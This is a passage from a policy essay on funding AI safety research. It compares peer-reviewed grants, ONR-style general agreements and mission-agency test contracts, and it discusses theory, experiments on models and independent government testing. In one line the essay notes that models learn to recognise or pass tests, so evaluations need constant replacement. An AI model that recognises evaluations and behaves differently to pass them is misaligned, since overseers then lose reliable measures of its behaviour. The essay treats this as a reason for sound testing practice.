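| Who picks the projects? | Peer reviewers, with a way to rescue disputed proposals | Staff scientists, after consulting outsiders | Specialists who do not answer to the officials buying the system |
| On what terms, and for how long? | Grants of three to five years, for people or computing | One general agreement per university, with renewable orders for one or two years | Contracts with milestones for 6 to 12 months, and a permanent budget for updates |
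| What access is needed? | Usually little | The inside of frontier models, and computing | The exact system that the agency will use |
| May researchers publish? | Yes | Yes, after a short security review | Methods and overall results, but not the test questions |

Theory fits the basic-science model best. Examples include defining what it would mean for a system to pursue the intended goal and proving limits on what a group of agents can do. One grantmaker's essay, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, favours technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to AI systems far more capable than people. No agency could use a demonstration after 12 months to check whether the work would apply to such systems. Mission agencies can pay for theory, as ARIA did, but ARIA also changed its programme's direction partway through. For a theorist, a promise of lasting funding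 matters more than whether it comes from NSF or a defence agency.

ONR's methods would help most with experimental work on models. Researchers in this area look for the causes of a model's behaviour or test ways to correct it, and they need freedom and speed. Conrad's contract offers a way to get both, because the office could add a project in weeks without renegotiating the legal terms. The office could sign similar general agreements with AI companies, covering access and publication, so that professors would not each have to negotiate alone. A company could ask to remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but the office would make the final decision and every paper would state what had been removed.

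Projects of one or two years suit this work, as long as a group that is learning something is likely to be renewed. Each project should also include money to repeat its main experiment on a newer model. At the rate METR currently measures, nearly seven doublings will occur between the start and end of a two-year project. If the effect persists in the newer model, the researchers have probably found something general. If it has vanished, other people need to know before they build on it.

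Tests for government use belong with a mission agency. A hospital regulator and an army have different concerns about the same model, and a professor can't be expected to know them. Much of this work resembles what Isaiah Bowman's committee called background research, which a government laboratory can plan in advance. It needs a permanent team to keep replacing the tests as models learn to pass or recognise them. Milestones are also reasonable, because an agency can hide known faults in a model and pay the contractor according to how many the test finds.

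The testers should not report to the people who want the system in service. DARPA hopes its research will speed up the adoption of AI, and an official with that goal may be reluctant to accept a test that most systems fail. The Pentagon could use a test that it helped NIST's centre design, and let the centre report the result to both Congress and the Pentagon.
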